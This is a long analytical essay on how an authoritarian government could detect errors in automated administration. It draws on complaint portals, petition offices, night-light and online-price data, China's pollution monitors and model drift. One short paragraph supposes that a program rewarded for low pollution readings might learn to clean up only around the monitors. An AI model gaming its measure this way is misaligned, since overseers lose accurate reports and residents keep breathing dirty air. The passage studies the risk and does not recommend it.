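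Only the engineers and auditors who look after the software could still object. They would need the same protection as officials, and there would be far fewer of them. If five engineers see an error and each has a 2 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that anybody does is about 10 per cent, compared with 87 per cent for 100 officials. To match the officials, each engineer would need about a one in three chance of reporting it, even though the ruler could easily find out which of the five had done so.

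## Petitions and online complaint portals under authoritarian rule

If a ruler replaced his officials with software, many citizens would notice its mistakes before any engineer did. The mother in the allowance example knows that her payment has stopped. If she could tell the ruler directly, he might not need a clerk to pass on the message.

Authoritarian governments have long invited complaints and petitions. The Soviet Union and communist Bulgaria had institutions through which citizens could contact officials, and China now has petition offices, telephone hotlines and online portals. So far, these governments have always had officials who could investigate what citizens reported.

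### Why rulers without free elections want complaints

A ruler who has suppressed free elections, the free press and opposition parties needs another way to learn that people are unhappy. Dimitrov (2014), in *What the Party Wanted to Know*, argues that communist governments relied mainly on complaints to learn what people thought was going wrong. His evidence from Bulgaria includes about 2,000 files from the ruling party's research centre. The party's leaders used complaints to find failing policies, track corruption and judge how much people trusted the party.

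In a 2023 interview with the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, Dimitrov compared complaints with surveillance. People who suspect they are being watched may pretend to be loyal, but a man asking for his unpaid pension has no reason to hide the problem. Dimitrov overstates the point when he says that such people don't lie, since some applicants exaggerate their needs and some neighbours complain out of spite. But exaggerated complaints make the government look worse than it is, while reports from frightened officials make it look better, so a ruler learns something by comparing the two.

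People must also get something in return. Distelhorst and Hou (2017), in *Constituency Service under Nondemocratic Rule*, suggest that a citizen writes to the government only if

*a* × *B* > *c*,

where *a* is the chance she sees of getting a useful answer, *B* is what the answer is worth to her and *c* is the cost of writing, mostly her time. If the government ignores her, she lowers her estimate of *a* and may never write again. A ruler who wants to keep hearing from people therefore has to answer a fair number of letters, including dull ones from people who pose no threat to him.

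### One complaint by three routes

Chen, Pan and Xu (2016) invented a family for an experiment in *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness*. A man and his wife have lost their jobs and have a sick mother and a son at school to support, and their residential committee has refused them *dibao*, a cash benefit for poor households. Requests about *dibao* are common in China, and a man in this position would have several ways to complain.

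A resident of a Chinese county can complain on the forum on the county government's website. About 80 per cent of the forums in one experiment asked for a name and 60 per cent for a telephone number, and fewer than 5 per cent published messages without reviewing them first. An information office, which reports to the head of the county government, answers the message or forwards it to the responsible department. It typically also sends the county's leaders a regular summary of complaints, often weekly. The office and the department both receive performance scores that depend on how fully and quickly they handle requests. The resident can also address the county's party secretary by name on a national message board run by the website of the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper.

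A resident of most Chinese cities can call 12345, the general government hotline. An operator turns the call into a work order and sends it to a department or local office with a deadline. Beijing has the best-known system for scoring how these complaints are handled. Since 2019 the city has called people back to ask whether anybody contacted them, whether the problem was solved and whether they were satisfied. It ranks its subdistricts and townships each month on the answers.

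The oldest route is the petition office, which accepts letters and visits. Under national rules, the office has 15 days to decide whether to take a case, and the responsible agency then has 60 days to deal with it, or 90 with an extension. The petitioner can ask the next level of government to review the outcome, and then the level above that. Each review can take up to 30 days. After the second review, the offices stop accepting the same complaint. The official steps alone can take about five and a half months.

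Whichever route he chooses, his complaint will probably reach the county's civil affairs department, which is likely to consult the committee that refused him and may send him back to it. One of the more helpful replies in the experiment explained the income limit and told the man to take his details to the township office.

### What the number of complaints means

The number of complaints that reach a government is

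complaints = *N* × *s*,

where *N* is the number of people harmed and *s* is the share of them who complain. If a policy harms 10,000 people and 20 per cent complain, 2,000 complaints arrive. If it harms 20,000 but fear cuts the share to 5 per cent, only 1,000 arrive. A ruler who looks only at the total will think that the problem has halved when it has doubled.

*s* can also fall for reasons other than fear. Suppose 2,000 people complain, 57 per cent of them get no useful answer, and half of these give up on complaining. If the same people have the same problem next year, only 1,430 will complain, a fall of more than a quarter even though the government has solved nothing.

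Dimitrov found in the archives that complaints fell as the communist governments of Eastern Europe approached collapse. He had expected them to rise as people grew angrier. Party insiders correctly took the decline to mean that people no longer trusted the government enough to ask it for anything. Xi Zhongxun, a Chinese leader and the father of Xi Jinping, also believed that more complaints meant more trust. Dimitrov thinks people who stop complaining are more likely to protest. By his count, China has the lowest rate of complaints of any communist country he studied, which might be a worrying sign for its leaders.

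By the 1980s, according to Dimitrov, Bulgaria's rulers had excellent information about how unpopular they were. They believed it, but it did not save them, because the economy was too weak for them to win people back with benefits.

A government can't tell how many people have a grievance from the number of complaints alone, because 1,000 complaints could mean 5,000 aggrieved people who feel safe complaining or 20,000 who are mostly too frightened to. Surveys help only a little. In one that Chen and colleagues cite, 9.9 per cent of residents of Chinese provincial capitals had made a complaint or suggestion to their local government, but that figure leaves out people who wanted to and didn't.

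Comparisons are more reliable than totals. If fear lowers *s* equally everywhere, a district with four times as many complaints per person as its neighbour still has about four times the share of people in trouble. The comparison fails where fear varies, and fear probably varies most by subject. Distelhorst and Hou read 100 letters that ten Chinese cities had posted online. About a third concerned benefits and only four reported corruption, although officials had probably screened the letters before posting them.

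A sudden error in one place can stand out even when most people keep quiet. Suppose the mountain districts normally send 20 complaints a month about the child allowance. If these arrive independently, the number will exceed 35 by chance less than once in 500 months. When the faulty software stops 6,000 payments, 300 more complaints arrive if 5 per cent of the families complain, and 60 more if 1 per cent do. The error would be lost in the ordinary variation only if fewer than about one family in 400 complained. But someone has to count complaints by district and subject to notice the increase, and a fault that grows slowly over several years would be much harder to see.

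### Three experiments on who gets an answer

Chen and colleagues tried to send the unemployed man's request to every county forum they could find in China and succeeded in 2,103 counties. They randomly assigned each county one of four versions. The first only asked for help. In the second, the man added that his neighbours had the same problem and would "figure out what we can do together" if the county did nothing. In the third, he threatened to report the matter to higher officials, and in the fourth, he said he was a long-time Communist Party member. The researchers checked for answers after 10 and 20 working days.

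| Version of the request | Any reply | Reply that the public could read | Reply that explained how to get the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 32% | 21% | 18% |
| Hint of joint action | 42% | 32% | 25% |
| Threat to report upward | 40% | 26% | 23% |
| Party loyalty | 36% | 25% | 18% |

Both threats clearly made a reply more likely. The effect of party loyalty was too small to distinguish from chance. The hint's effect is surprising because the hint was mild, and most people who commented on the design in advance had thought it too weak to work.

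The threat to report upward made officials more likely to reply, but no more likely to publish the replies they wrote. Chen and colleagues think county officials wanted to settle the matter before their superiors heard of it. If so, complaints can put pressure on local officials without the capital learning anything. The man may get his benefit, but if the committee has misread the rule for everyone, its mistake will look like an error in one case that the county has already dealt with.

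Between July 2012 and August 2013, Distelhorst and Hou sent 1,225 letters to the "mayor's mailboxes" of Chinese cities. They wrote as invented job seekers, migrant workers, graduates and business owners asking about benefits, the minimum wage, taxes or starting a company. City governments gave useful answers to 43 per cent of the letters. An earlier study recorded 33 per cent for local bureaucrats in Italy, and several studies found between 19 and 57 per cent for American state legislators. The comparison with legislators somewhat favours the Chinese cities, because a city government has far more staff than a legislator.

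In Distelhorst and Hou's study, a graduate who wanted to start a business and a migrant worker received about equally good service, though neither seemed likely to protest. Cities answered more letters where farming made up less of the economy and where workers had gone on strike more often. A city's revenue made no clear difference. Distelhorst and Hou infer that governments put more effort into answering letters where more people need something from the state. But the comparisons between cities are observational, so some other feature of these cities may explain the pattern.

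Both experiments counted replies, and neither could show that anybody's life improved. *Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?* (Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues, 2024) measured results. China's environment ministry automatically monitors 24,620 large polluting plants and publishes their emissions hourly. From May to December 2020, the researchers checked daily for plants that had broken the limits. They did nothing about violations in a control group, a randomly assigned one in seven plants. For about five in seven, volunteers complained privately to the regulator or the firm. For the rest, volunteers posted the complaint on Weibo, a Chinese social media platform, and tagged the local regulator.

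Public complaints cut later violations by more than 60 per cent compared with the control group, while private complaints with almost the same wording cut them by about 25 per cent. Average sulphur dioxide concentrations from plants in the public group fell by 12.2 per cent. The researchers also paid to add about ten likes and shares to half of the public posts, which raised the chance of a reply by 40 per cent and the chance of an on-site investigation by nearly 65 per cent. Plants that nobody complained about did not pollute more as a result. The volunteers received 1,161 official responses to nearly 3,000 complaints, according to Dialogue Earth.

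The regulators already had data on every violation, so the only new information in the complaints was that members of the public objected. Before the experiment, regulators had told the researchers that local politicians pressed them to be lenient with important firms, but that a protest over pollution could end a career. Buntaine and colleagues conclude that public complaints shifted the regulators' attention from economic growth to the risk of unrest. Stanford SCCEI's *Does Citizen Participation Affect Environmental Governance in China?* adds that a lack of public pressure explains the weak enforcement better than a staff shortage does.

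The complaints therefore mainly affected the fourth step of error correction, the decision to act, because officials feared their superiors or a crowd. A program that handles complaints has no career at risk, and would respond to a popular post only if its designers had programmed it to.

### Reducing complaints without solving problems

An official whose superiors judge him by the number of complaints can lower it by solving problems, which reduces the number of problems (*N*), or by making it harder or more dangerous to complain, which reduces the share that people report (*s*). Halving either has the same effect on his score, and frightening people often takes less effort than solving their problems.

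For years, China's central government ranked provinces by how many of their residents came to Beijing to petition, so local governments sent people to intercept them. They took petitioners off trains or out of hostels and held some in unofficial detention centres known as black jails, which Human Rights Watch documented in 2009. The central government ended the ranking in 2013, but local officials still have reasons to keep petitioners out of the capital.

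Offices can game other scores too. An office scored on speed can reply quickly without addressing the complaint. One scored on satisfaction may press callers for a good rating, or give in to an unreasonable demand to avoid losing points. *Responsiveness in Flux*, a conference paper from April 2026, studied 670,000 posts between Chinese citizens and their governments. When mayors were in line for promotion, officials added more symbolic gestures to their replies but did not offer better solutions.

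Complaints also tend to return to the office that caused them. Calls to China's national pollution hotline, for example, go to the local environmental agency, even when the complaint is that the agency has ignored a factory for years. Petition rules forbid officials to pass an accusation of wrongdoing to the person accused, but an ordinary complaint about a decision can go back to the office that made it, because that office usually has the file and the legal power to change the decision. Higher levels of government can at least see the hotline complaints, so they could notice that one agency keeps receiving the same complaint.

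Dimitrov found that ethnic minorities in both Bulgaria and China made few complaints. Both governments also had trouble recruiting informants among these minorities, whom they treated worse than any other group. They therefore knew the least about them, and relied on repression and forced assimilation instead.

### AI on both sides of the counter

AI could make complaining much easier. It can explain a rule to someone who doesn't read official language well, find the right form and write the letter, which lowers *c* in Distelhorst and Hou's condition. The ruler would then hear from some people who had previously kept quiet.

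A ruler might also receive far more complaints than his offices can handle. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) examined 2,288 services in 12 countries for surges in demand that AI may have caused. It counted only cases in which officials or a reputable outside source had blamed AI, and found 84 potential cases in 11 jurisdictions. Ten of these cases involved complaints to regulators, and officials blamed AI in 58 of the 84. For instance, some German social courts attributed a 55 per cent rise in cases in 2025 largely to AI, and some of the letters they received ran to more than 4,000 pages.

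In 87 per cent of the cases, people had used AI to write long or legally sophisticated text and then submitted it themselves. Most seemed to be acting in good faith. Schmitz and colleagues do not claim to have proved that AI caused the surges, some of which began before ChatGPT appeared, and they describe the strain so far as moderate. Their search did not cover China, so the study shows what can happen to a complaints system but not how an authoritarian government would react.

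Cheap writing also makes complaint numbers harder to interpret. If each person who complains sends *k* messages and *F* messages are fake, the government receives

*N* × *s* × *k* + *F*.

In the past *k* was usually small and few people bothered to invent complaints, so the total gave some indication of *N* × *s*. Now a local boss could hide 2,000 genuine complaints about himself among 18,000 invented ones about potholes. A filter that catches 95 per cent of the fakes and wrongly discards 10 per cent of the genuine complaints would leave 900 fakes and 1,800 genuine complaints. That is a good result unless the 200 lost complaints are the unusual ones. A filter that rejected all text written by AI would do worse, because it would exclude complaints from the people who most needed help with writing.

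In 21 cases in the study, governments used AI tools to cope with the surge, and in 14 they made applying harder or more expensive. Japanese authorities, for example, blocked some internet addresses during a public consultation. Schmitz and colleagues recommend secure digital identity, which would let a government limit each person to a reasonable number of requests. This may be a good compromise in a democracy. Where people fear the ruler, complaining under a verified name is more dangerous, so a measure that brings *k* down to 1 may also bring *s* close to zero.

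Governments already use AI to sort requests, draft standard letters and, in some countries, decide routine cases. In February 2025 the Futian district of Shenzhen introduced about 70 "digital employees" that ran on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek and whose tasks included sorting residents' requests. Such software could read all the letters together, which busy offices often fail to do. It could detect within days that hundreds of families in the mountain districts had sent headmasters' letters about the same missing entry.

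### Who goes to look

Complaints have to be checked before they can be treated as fact. In the pollution experiment, a complaint backed by monitoring data was not enough for a penalty, because a monitor can malfunction or give an odd reading while a plant is starting up. The law required inspectors to visit first. Researchers who joined some of these visits learned that almost all the large plants already owned the necessary cleaning equipment but sometimes switched it off to save money.

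Software can do part of this work remotely. It could phone the headmaster as easily as a supervisor could, and it could phone all 6,000 families whose allowance had stopped, which no ministry has enough staff to do. For a simple question such as whether a child attends school, that may be enough. But if the program only consults the school register, the effect is the same as sending the complaint back to the office that caused it, even though software has replaced that office.

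Other facts are harder to establish by telephone. A headmaster who has invented pupils, for example, will say that they exist. AI can both read and forge documents, and Schmitz and colleagues' cases include fake medical certificates in Brazil. Dimitrov says that China still employs vast numbers of human informants despite its cameras and message monitoring, because officials often cannot tell from the recordings what people intend.

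A ruler could keep a small team to investigate a random sample of the complaints that the software had rejected. If the team found that 30 out of 100 were justified, the software was probably wrong in between 20 and 40 per cent of its rejections. A sample of this size would reveal common errors with little work but would probably miss rare ones, since a fault behind one rejection in 1,000 has only about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in it.

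The investigators would need the protection that independent officials have, and permission to visit people who had never complained. Without those visits, they would miss families who gave up after the first refusal, and their sample would look better each year as more people stopped complaining.

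## Night lights and other data that officials cannot rewrite

Complaints and official reports come from people who may be afraid of the ruler. After the Soviet census of 1937 produced unwelcome results, the government executed the civil servants in charge, according to the Becker Friedman Institute, a research centre at the University of Chicago. A ruler who does this can hardly trust his next census. But some measurements don't depend on frightened people. Satellites record light, crops and haze, automatic instruments sample the air, and shops publish their prices online.

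Senior officials in such states have the same problem as the ruler. Li Keqiang, later China's premier, reportedly told the American ambassador in 2007 that he had little trust in his province's output figures and instead watched electricity use, rail freight and bank lending.

### Turning light into an estimate of output

Henderson, Storeygard and Weil (2012), in *Measuring Economic Growth from Outer Space*, estimated economic growth from the light that towns and roads give off at night. Their data came from US Air Force weather satellites, whose sensors detect clouds by moonlight. Each satellite passes over every place on Earth between 8.30 and 10 pm local time. Government scientists discard nights with cloud, bright moonlight, late summer sunsets, northern lights or forest fires, which leaves an average of 39 usable nights a year. They average these nights into a map of squares, each a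 little under one square kilometre at the equator, with a brightness from 0 to 63.

The maps show large economic changes. Between 1992 and 2008 South Korea's output grew by 119 per cent and its average brightness by 72 per cent, while North Korea's brightness fell by 7 per cent. Ilakaka, a truck stop in Madagascar, gave off no visible light until people discovered sapphires nearby in 1998, and it brightened quickly over the next five years.

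To get from light to output, Henderson and colleagues distinguish true growth (*y*), officially reported growth (*z*) and growth in light (*x*). They assume that

*z* = *y* + error in the official figures,

*x* = *β* × *y* + error in the lights.

They estimate *β* at just over 1, so an economy that grows by 10 per cent gives off about 10 per cent more light. A researcher who sees only the light has to work backwards, using the regression

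*z* = *ψ* × *x* + remainder.

Here *ψ* is an elasticity, the percentage change in output that goes with a 1 per cent change in light. Across 188 countries from 1992 to 2008 it was about 0.3. If a country's lights grow 10 per cent more than usual, the best guess is that its output has grown 3 per cent more than usual.

The answer is 3 per cent and not 10 because the lights are noisy. In the model,

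*ψ* = (1/*β*) × (share of the variation in *x* that comes from *y*).

With *β* close to 1, an elasticity of 0.3 means that only about 30 per cent of the variation in light growth reflects economic growth. The rest comes from the sensors and from differences in what each country produces. Making more steel, for example, gives off more light than writing more software.

Random mistakes in the official figures do not change *ψ*, because the figures are as likely to be too high as too low. Among poor and middle-income countries, Henderson and colleagues found similar elasticities in those with good statistics and those with bad ones.

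They also combined official growth figures with estimates from night lights. Two unreliable measurements are better than one if their errors are unrelated, and for countries with very poor statistics the best estimate gives each about half the weight. If the government reports growth of 6 per cent and the estimate from night lights is 3 per cent, the combined estimate is about 4.5 per cent. Some of the combined estimates differed from the official ones by as much as three percentage points a year.

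This method works better when a statistics office is careless than when it is dishonest, because averaging leaves half of a deliberate exaggeration in place. Someone must also keep the two measures separate. If an automated state used night lights to calculate its official output figures, the errors in the two measures would be correlated, and comparing them would reveal much less.

### How much dictators exaggerate growth

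A government can inflate its growth figures far more easily than it can increase the light a whole country gives off at night. *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (Martinez, 2022) used this difference to measure how much governments exaggerate growth in gross domestic product (GDP), the usual measure of a country's output.

Suppose a government reports 1 + *σ* times the true growth rate, where *σ* is 0 if it is honest. If true output rises by *ψ* per cent for every 1 per cent increase in light, reported output rises by (1 + *σ*) × *ψ* per cent. We would therefore expect a higher elasticity of reported output to light in autocracies if they exaggerate growth and democracies don't. For example, if the elasticity is 0.30 in democracies and 0.405 in autocracies, the ratio is 1.35, so *σ* is 0.35 in autocracies.

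Martinez compared 184 countries from 1992 to 2013 and found that the elasticity of reported GDP to night lights was higher in more authoritarian ones. He estimates that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35 per cent, so they would report true growth of 2 per cent as 2.7 per cent. An earlier draft put the overstatement at 15 to 30 per cent in the most authoritarian regimes.

Small exaggerations of annual growth compound over time. An economy that grows by 4 per cent a year is 1.04²⁰ = 2.19 times its original size after 20 years. If the government reports 5.4 per cent every year, the economy appears to be 1.054²⁰ = 2.86 times its original size. A ruler who believed these figures would overestimate the size of his economy by 31 per cent, and might plan his army or his borrowing accordingly.

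The elasticity could also differ for reasons other than exaggeration, since autocracies may have different industries, fewer large cities or less reliable electricity. Martinez allowed for many such differences, and the gap remained. He also found that it was wider when governments had more reason to exaggerate or faced fewer constraints. For instance, the gap appeared after countries became too rich to qualify for some foreign aid, when looking poor no longer helped them get it.

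His most persuasive test breaks GDP into its parts. As he explained in the Harris School of Public Policy's *Q&A* (2022), the exaggeration appears in public investment and government consumption but not in trade, which other countries can check against their own records. If autocracies gave off less light for the same output, the gap should have appeared in their trade figures too.

### Doubts about the estimate

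One innocent explanation follows from the formula for *ψ*. Growth tends to be more erratic in autocracies than in democracies, so more of the variation in autocracies' light growth is real, which raises the elasticity even if nobody lies. With *β* equal to 1, a 59 per cent larger variance in true growth would raise the elasticity from 0.30 to 0.405. This probably accounts for some of the gap, but it doesn't explain why the gap depends on foreign aid or disappears in trade.

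*Aggregation Bias in Proxy Measurement* (2026) shows that the elasticity also depends on the size of the areas that researchers compare and on how unevenly activity is spread within them. In the United States and Italy it is close to one for very small areas, but in Indonesia it starts lower and rises towards one as the areas get larger. If dictatorships and democracies are laid out differently, their elasticities could differ too.

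Zhang, Gibson and Deng found a fault in the night-lights data themselves. They compared readings from the older satellites, which supplied Martinez's main data, with local GDP in the United States and China, and found that the readings make rich and poor places look more alike than they are. Chiovelli, Michalopoulos and colleagues (2025) have since corrected the record from 1992 to 2023 for this and other faults, and their version better predicts local development in low-income settings. Repeating Martinez's comparison with the corrected data would be a good test of his result.

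*Reconsidering Regime Type and Growth* (Magee and Doces, 2015), an earlier comparison of growth figures with night lights, also found that dictatorships exaggerate their growth. It put the difference at roughly one percentage point a year, which is about what Martinez's 35 per cent implies for an economy growing at 3 per cent. *Revisiting the relationship between economic freedom and development* (Alvarez, Geloso and Scheck, 2024) uses Martinez's corrected figures to retest earlier research. Autocracies probably do exaggerate their growth, but the exact percentage is much less certain.

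The estimate also describes autocracies as a group, and night lights cannot prove that a particular government exaggerated its growth. In the poor and middle-income countries with the best statistics, Henderson and colleagues' predictions of total growth over about 13 years typically differed from the official figure by around 17 per cent. A government that exaggerated 4 per cent annual growth at Martinez's average rate for 13 years would overstate its output by about 19 per cent, which is hardly more than that typical gap.

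A ruler who suspects that cities are inflating their GDP can check whether they rank higher for reported GDP than for brightness at night. *Social Media Can Suppress or Fuel Misinformation at Its Source* (2025) uses this comparison in one of its tests, subtracting each Chinese city's GDP rank from its brightness rank. A city that ranks 80th for brightness and 50th for GDP scores 30, which suggests that it has inflated its figures. Cities inflated less where articles on social media had disclosed specific economic data, though this correlation may have other causes.

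### What the lights miss

The brightness scale stops at 63. Only 0.1 per cent of squares reach that limit, but they include the centres of many rich cities, where output can grow without changing the reading. The processing also removes very faint light along with the noise. More than 99 per cent of Mozambique appears dark, although millions of people live and farm there.

Changes in street lighting can also distort the measurements. The sensors barely register blue light, so a city that replaces its orange sodium lamps with white LEDs may seem to dim even if its streets look just as bright to people there. The regression can adjust for a change that happens everywhere at once, but a country that switched faster than others would appear to have exaggerated its growth. This matters less for Martinez's estimate because his data end in 2013, before most cities had switched.

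Light can rise or fall for reasons that have little to do with output. Oil companies burn off unwanted gas, and the flares produce about 3 per cent of the light on land. Chapple's *Darkness Of The Donbas* attributes the dark areas on recent satellite images of eastern Ukraine to both depopulation and wartime power cuts. The images alone do not show how many people have left and how many remain without power.

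Lights may also react slowly to a crisis. When Indonesia's output fell by 13 per cent in 1998, its brightness fell by only 6 per cent. Henderson and colleagues found no general tendency for lights to respond less to bad years than to good ones, but they still think the data are best for measuring growth over long periods. A ruler would need other data to tell whether this year's policy is working.

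### Online prices in Argentina

Prices are easier to check because shops have to show them to customers. In early 2007 Argentina's government removed the official in charge of the consumer price index, and many economists soon stopped believing the index. The economist Alberto Cavallo tested it in "Online and Official Price Indexes" (2013). Every day, his software copied prices from the websites of a large supermarket in Argentina and one each in Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Venezuela.

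Between October 2007 and March 2011, the online prices roughly matched official inflation in the other four countries. In Argentina they rose by about 20 per cent a year, while the government reported about 8. The match in the other four countries makes the Argentine result convincing, because it shows that supermarkets' online prices can stand in for a national index when officials report inflation honestly.

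Cavallo's price data covered mostly food and household goods and left out rent and most services. A government could also freeze the prices of the products that outsiders were tracking. It would then have to supply those products at the frozen price or leave the shelves empty, and either is harder than changing an official figure.

Outsiders could measure the error almost from the start, but Argentina's government had a reason to keep the false index, since low official inflation reduced what it owed on some of its bonds. In 2011 it fined private economists who published higher estimates. The International Monetary Fund formally censured Argentina in 2013, but it took an opposition election victory to restore a credible index, which returned in 2016.

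### China's automated pollution monitors

China's central government has tried to stop relying on officials for measurements. For years cities reported their own air quality, and their leaders' careers depended partly on the results. From 2013 the government built about 1,500 automatic monitoring stations in 367 cities.

*Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) compares pollution readings just before and after each city's monitoring became automatic. Installing a new monitor does not make the air worse, so a jump in the readings on that day shows how much the old reports had understated pollution. Across 654 such comparisons, reported levels of PM10, a measure of fine airborne particles, rose immediately by 35 per cent and stayed higher.

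The readings rose in more than 70 per cent of cities, according to the American Economic Association, so the cheating was widespread. Greenstone and colleagues also found that poorer and more polluted cities had hidden more pollution, so the old figures were least accurate where people most needed accurate ones. After automation, residents searched online more often for face masks and air filters.

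Automation made it harder to alter the data but no harder to alter the air around the sensors. City environmental bureaus still looked after the stations, and some staff sprayed water near the instruments to lower the readings. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (Fisman, Wang and Ye, 2026) describes how officials in Xi'an stuffed cotton or gauze into the samplers. They sometimes removed it when the readings fell suspiciously low and put it back when pollution rose.

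In 2016 the central government handed the stations to six private firms. It chose and paid the firms itself, and gave each one cities in several provinces to keep it from getting too close to local officials. The cities instead influenced the firms by giving them other business. Fisman and colleagues found that the chance that a city had awarded such business to its monitoring firm rose by 16.6 percentage points, from a base of 12.5 per cent. The increase came from cities whose leaders were still young enough for promotion.

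After a city signed such a contract, pollution readings from its stations fell, but satellite measurements of its air did not. Officials also took less action against polluting firms within 15 kilometres of a station. Fisman and colleagues estimate that in these cities the collusion cancelled between 65 and 130 per cent of the improvement the reform had brought.

Lin Yang (2026), in *Discussion of "Strategic Capture of Monitors"*, questions whether the satellite data can support that conclusion. Each satellite reading covers an area about 10 kilometres across. If a city moved its dirtiest workshops from beside the station to a few kilometres away, the station would show a real improvement and the satellite would show none, which is the same pattern that tampering would produce. A city might also hire its monitoring firm simply because the firm already has technicians in town. Yang points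 out that the reform at least made cheating more expensive, because a city that once needed only a hose now had to pay for a contract.

Some tampering certainly took place. In the city of Linfen, officials and staff of the monitoring firm blocked air inlets, sprayed the sensors, pointed electric fans at them and switched equipment off at night. Yang reports that this lowered the readings by 30 to 50 per cent. The authorities detained 16 people, and a court sentenced the former head of the environmental bureau to two years in prison.

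Democracies have a milder version of the problem. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021) tested more than 1,300 air monitors in the United States for suspicious gaps in their data. One in Jersey City took 33 per cent fewer samples on days with pollution alerts, and 14 metropolitan areas had clusters of monitors with similar patterns.

Officials can also improve a reading without touching the instrument. In 2003 China began to judge local leaders partly by several hundred stations that measured water quality in rivers. A station detects only pollution that flows down to it. According to the University of Chicago's *Using Political Incentives to Fight Pollution is Costly and Inefficient*, the leaders therefore tightened rules for factories just upstream and neglected those downstream. As a result, the readings no longer represented the river, although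 every one was accurate.

Night lights would probably become less reliable in the same way if a ruler promoted mayors for brightness. Satellites pass at a known hour, so mayors could light extra street lamps then, which is cheaper than building factories. The ruler could make this less tempting by keeping his measures secret or changing them often, but then honest mayors wouldn't know what he wanted.

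Replacing the mayors with software would remove their ambitions but not necessarily the gaming. A program rewarded for low pollution readings could also learn that it is cheaper to clean up around the monitors. This could happen without any intent to deceive, because the reward would be the same whether or not the rest of the city's air improved.

### Which errors outside data can reveal

Light, smoke and crops are physical, and their effects add up over large areas, so they are good checks on some of the most damaging lies told within a hierarchy, including the false grain reports that preceded China's famine. Angrist, Goldberg and Jolliffe (2021), in *Why Is Growth in Developing Countries So Hard to Measure?*, recommend satellite data on crop yields as a supplement to national accounts in poor countries, where farming is a large part of the economy and statistics offices are weak. Such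 data also help with the third step of error correction, because a ruler may believe satellite data when he wouldn't believe an official's report.

Many of the errors that a state makes leave no such trace.

| Error | What outside data can show | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| False harvest figures | How well crops grew in each district | Who has enough to eat |
| Exaggerated growth | Brightness over many years | Which figures somebody changed |
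| Hidden inflation | Prices in online shops | Rents, and prices in street markets |
| Hidden pollution | Haze over a whole city | The air in one street |
| Unlawful debts | Almost nothing | Whether each person owed the money |
| Wrongful refusals | Almost nothing | Whether each person qualified |
| Fear | Perhaps the size of a crowd | What the people in it think |

Satellite images of night lights would not reveal the mistake in the school allowance example. Suppose that 300,000 families live in the mountain districts and that the allowance makes up 5 per cent of recipients' income. When the software stops 6,000 payments, total income in the districts falls by 0.1 per cent. The lights might dim by a similar amount, far too little to notice.

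A better sensor would not solve this, because the state's mistake is about who is entitled to the money. A family loses the same amount whether the state stops the allowance correctly, because the pupil has left school, or wrongly, while she is still there. Robodebt's errors were even harder to see in financial data, where the money it wrongly recovered looked like a saving. Finding such errors requires checking cases against the facts, for example through random audits.

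Fear is the hardest thing to measure. A satellite could have counted the large crowd that Ceauşescu's officials assembled in Bucharest, but the count would not have shown how many people came out of fear.

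## How administrative models go wrong as society changes

The child allowance software was wrong from its first night. A program can also work well for years and then start making mistakes, with no change to its code, because the people it covers have changed. Engineers call it drift when a change in the population, or in what the data mean, makes an accurate model wrong. China's grain quotas had a similar fault in 1959, when officials still based them on old harvests.

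Drift affects any model that learns from past cases. Engineers give a program thousands of old applications with the right answers, and the program finds patterns linking the two. It then applies those patterns to new applicants, which works as long as the new applicants resemble the old ones.

### New applicants and new meanings

Suppose that a benefits agency's model gets 30 per cent of its decisions wrong for people with irregular income, such as seasonal workers, and 2 per cent wrong for everybody else. If a share *s* of applicants have irregular income, the overall error rate is

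0.30 × *s* + 0.02 × (1 − *s*).

In a normal year *s* is 5 per cent, so the model gets 3.4 per cent of all decisions wrong. Then a recession costs many people their steady jobs, *s* rises to 15 per cent, and the error rate rises to 6.2 per cent. The model handles each kind of case as well as before, but it now gets more of the cases it handles badly. Statisticians call this covariate shift, meaning that the mix of inputs changes while the relation between the inputs and the truth stays the same.

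In concept drift, that relation changes. The same agency might treat two adults at one address as a couple who share their income. If a fifth of applicants live with another adult, and 90 per cent of those applicants are in couples, the rule misjudges 2 per cent of all applicants. If rents then double, more friends might share flats while some couples move to cheaper towns. The inputs would look the same if a fifth of applicants still lived with another adult, but if only 70 per cent of those applicants were now in couples, the rule would misjudge 6 per cent of all applicants.

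*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) also defines label shift, in which the outcome becomes more or less common. For example, fewer people might commit fraud one year.

### Why the errors stay hidden

An agency can measure its error rate only by comparing its decisions with what turned out to be true, which it often learns late. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, calls this wait a "blind period". Banks learn of a fraudulent card payment after days or weeks, when the customer complains, but a hospital may wait years to find out whether a prediction was right. A recession could end before an agency confirmed that its model was failing.

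Some decisions prevent an agency from learning whether they were right. A state bank that refuses a market trader a loan never finds out whether she would have repaid it. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) found this kind of gap at the city of Barcelona's job-matching service, where an analyst searches a commercial platform and draws up a shortlist from the profiles it returns. The service kept no record of the profiles that the platform left out, and it did not systematically find out what happened to the people it shortlisted. Nobody aged 55 or over appeared among about 497,000 entries from 2017 to 2022, although this age group made up 15.6 per cent of the city's labour force. The audit could show that they were missing because it compared the entries with a separate labour force survey.

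A model's decisions also shape the data that engineers use to update it. Suppose 40 per cent of market traders once failed to repay their loans, so a bank's model refuses them all. Trade then recovers, and only 5 per cent would now fail to repay. The bank retrains the model every year on its latest loans, but none of those went to traders, so the refusals continue.

Researchers often have to assume that society won't change in ways that make their models wrong. *From the Fair Distribution of Predictions to the Fair Distribution* (2024), which studies long-term unemployment, assumes that an employment service's decisions don't change the make-up of the employed population. It concedes that this is strictly false, because some of the people the service helps will lose their jobs again and come back. The assumption might be far from true in a serious downturn, when people from previously stable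 industries lose their jobs and turn to the service.

### Comparing new applicants with old ones

The inputs, at least, are available immediately, so an agency can check whether its applicants have changed. According to *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023), which covers credit scoring, the most widely used measure is the population stability index. The agency sorts people into groups and compares the share in each group when engineers built the model (*q*) with the share now (*p*). It then adds up, over all the groups,

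(*p* − *q*) × ln(*p* / *q*).

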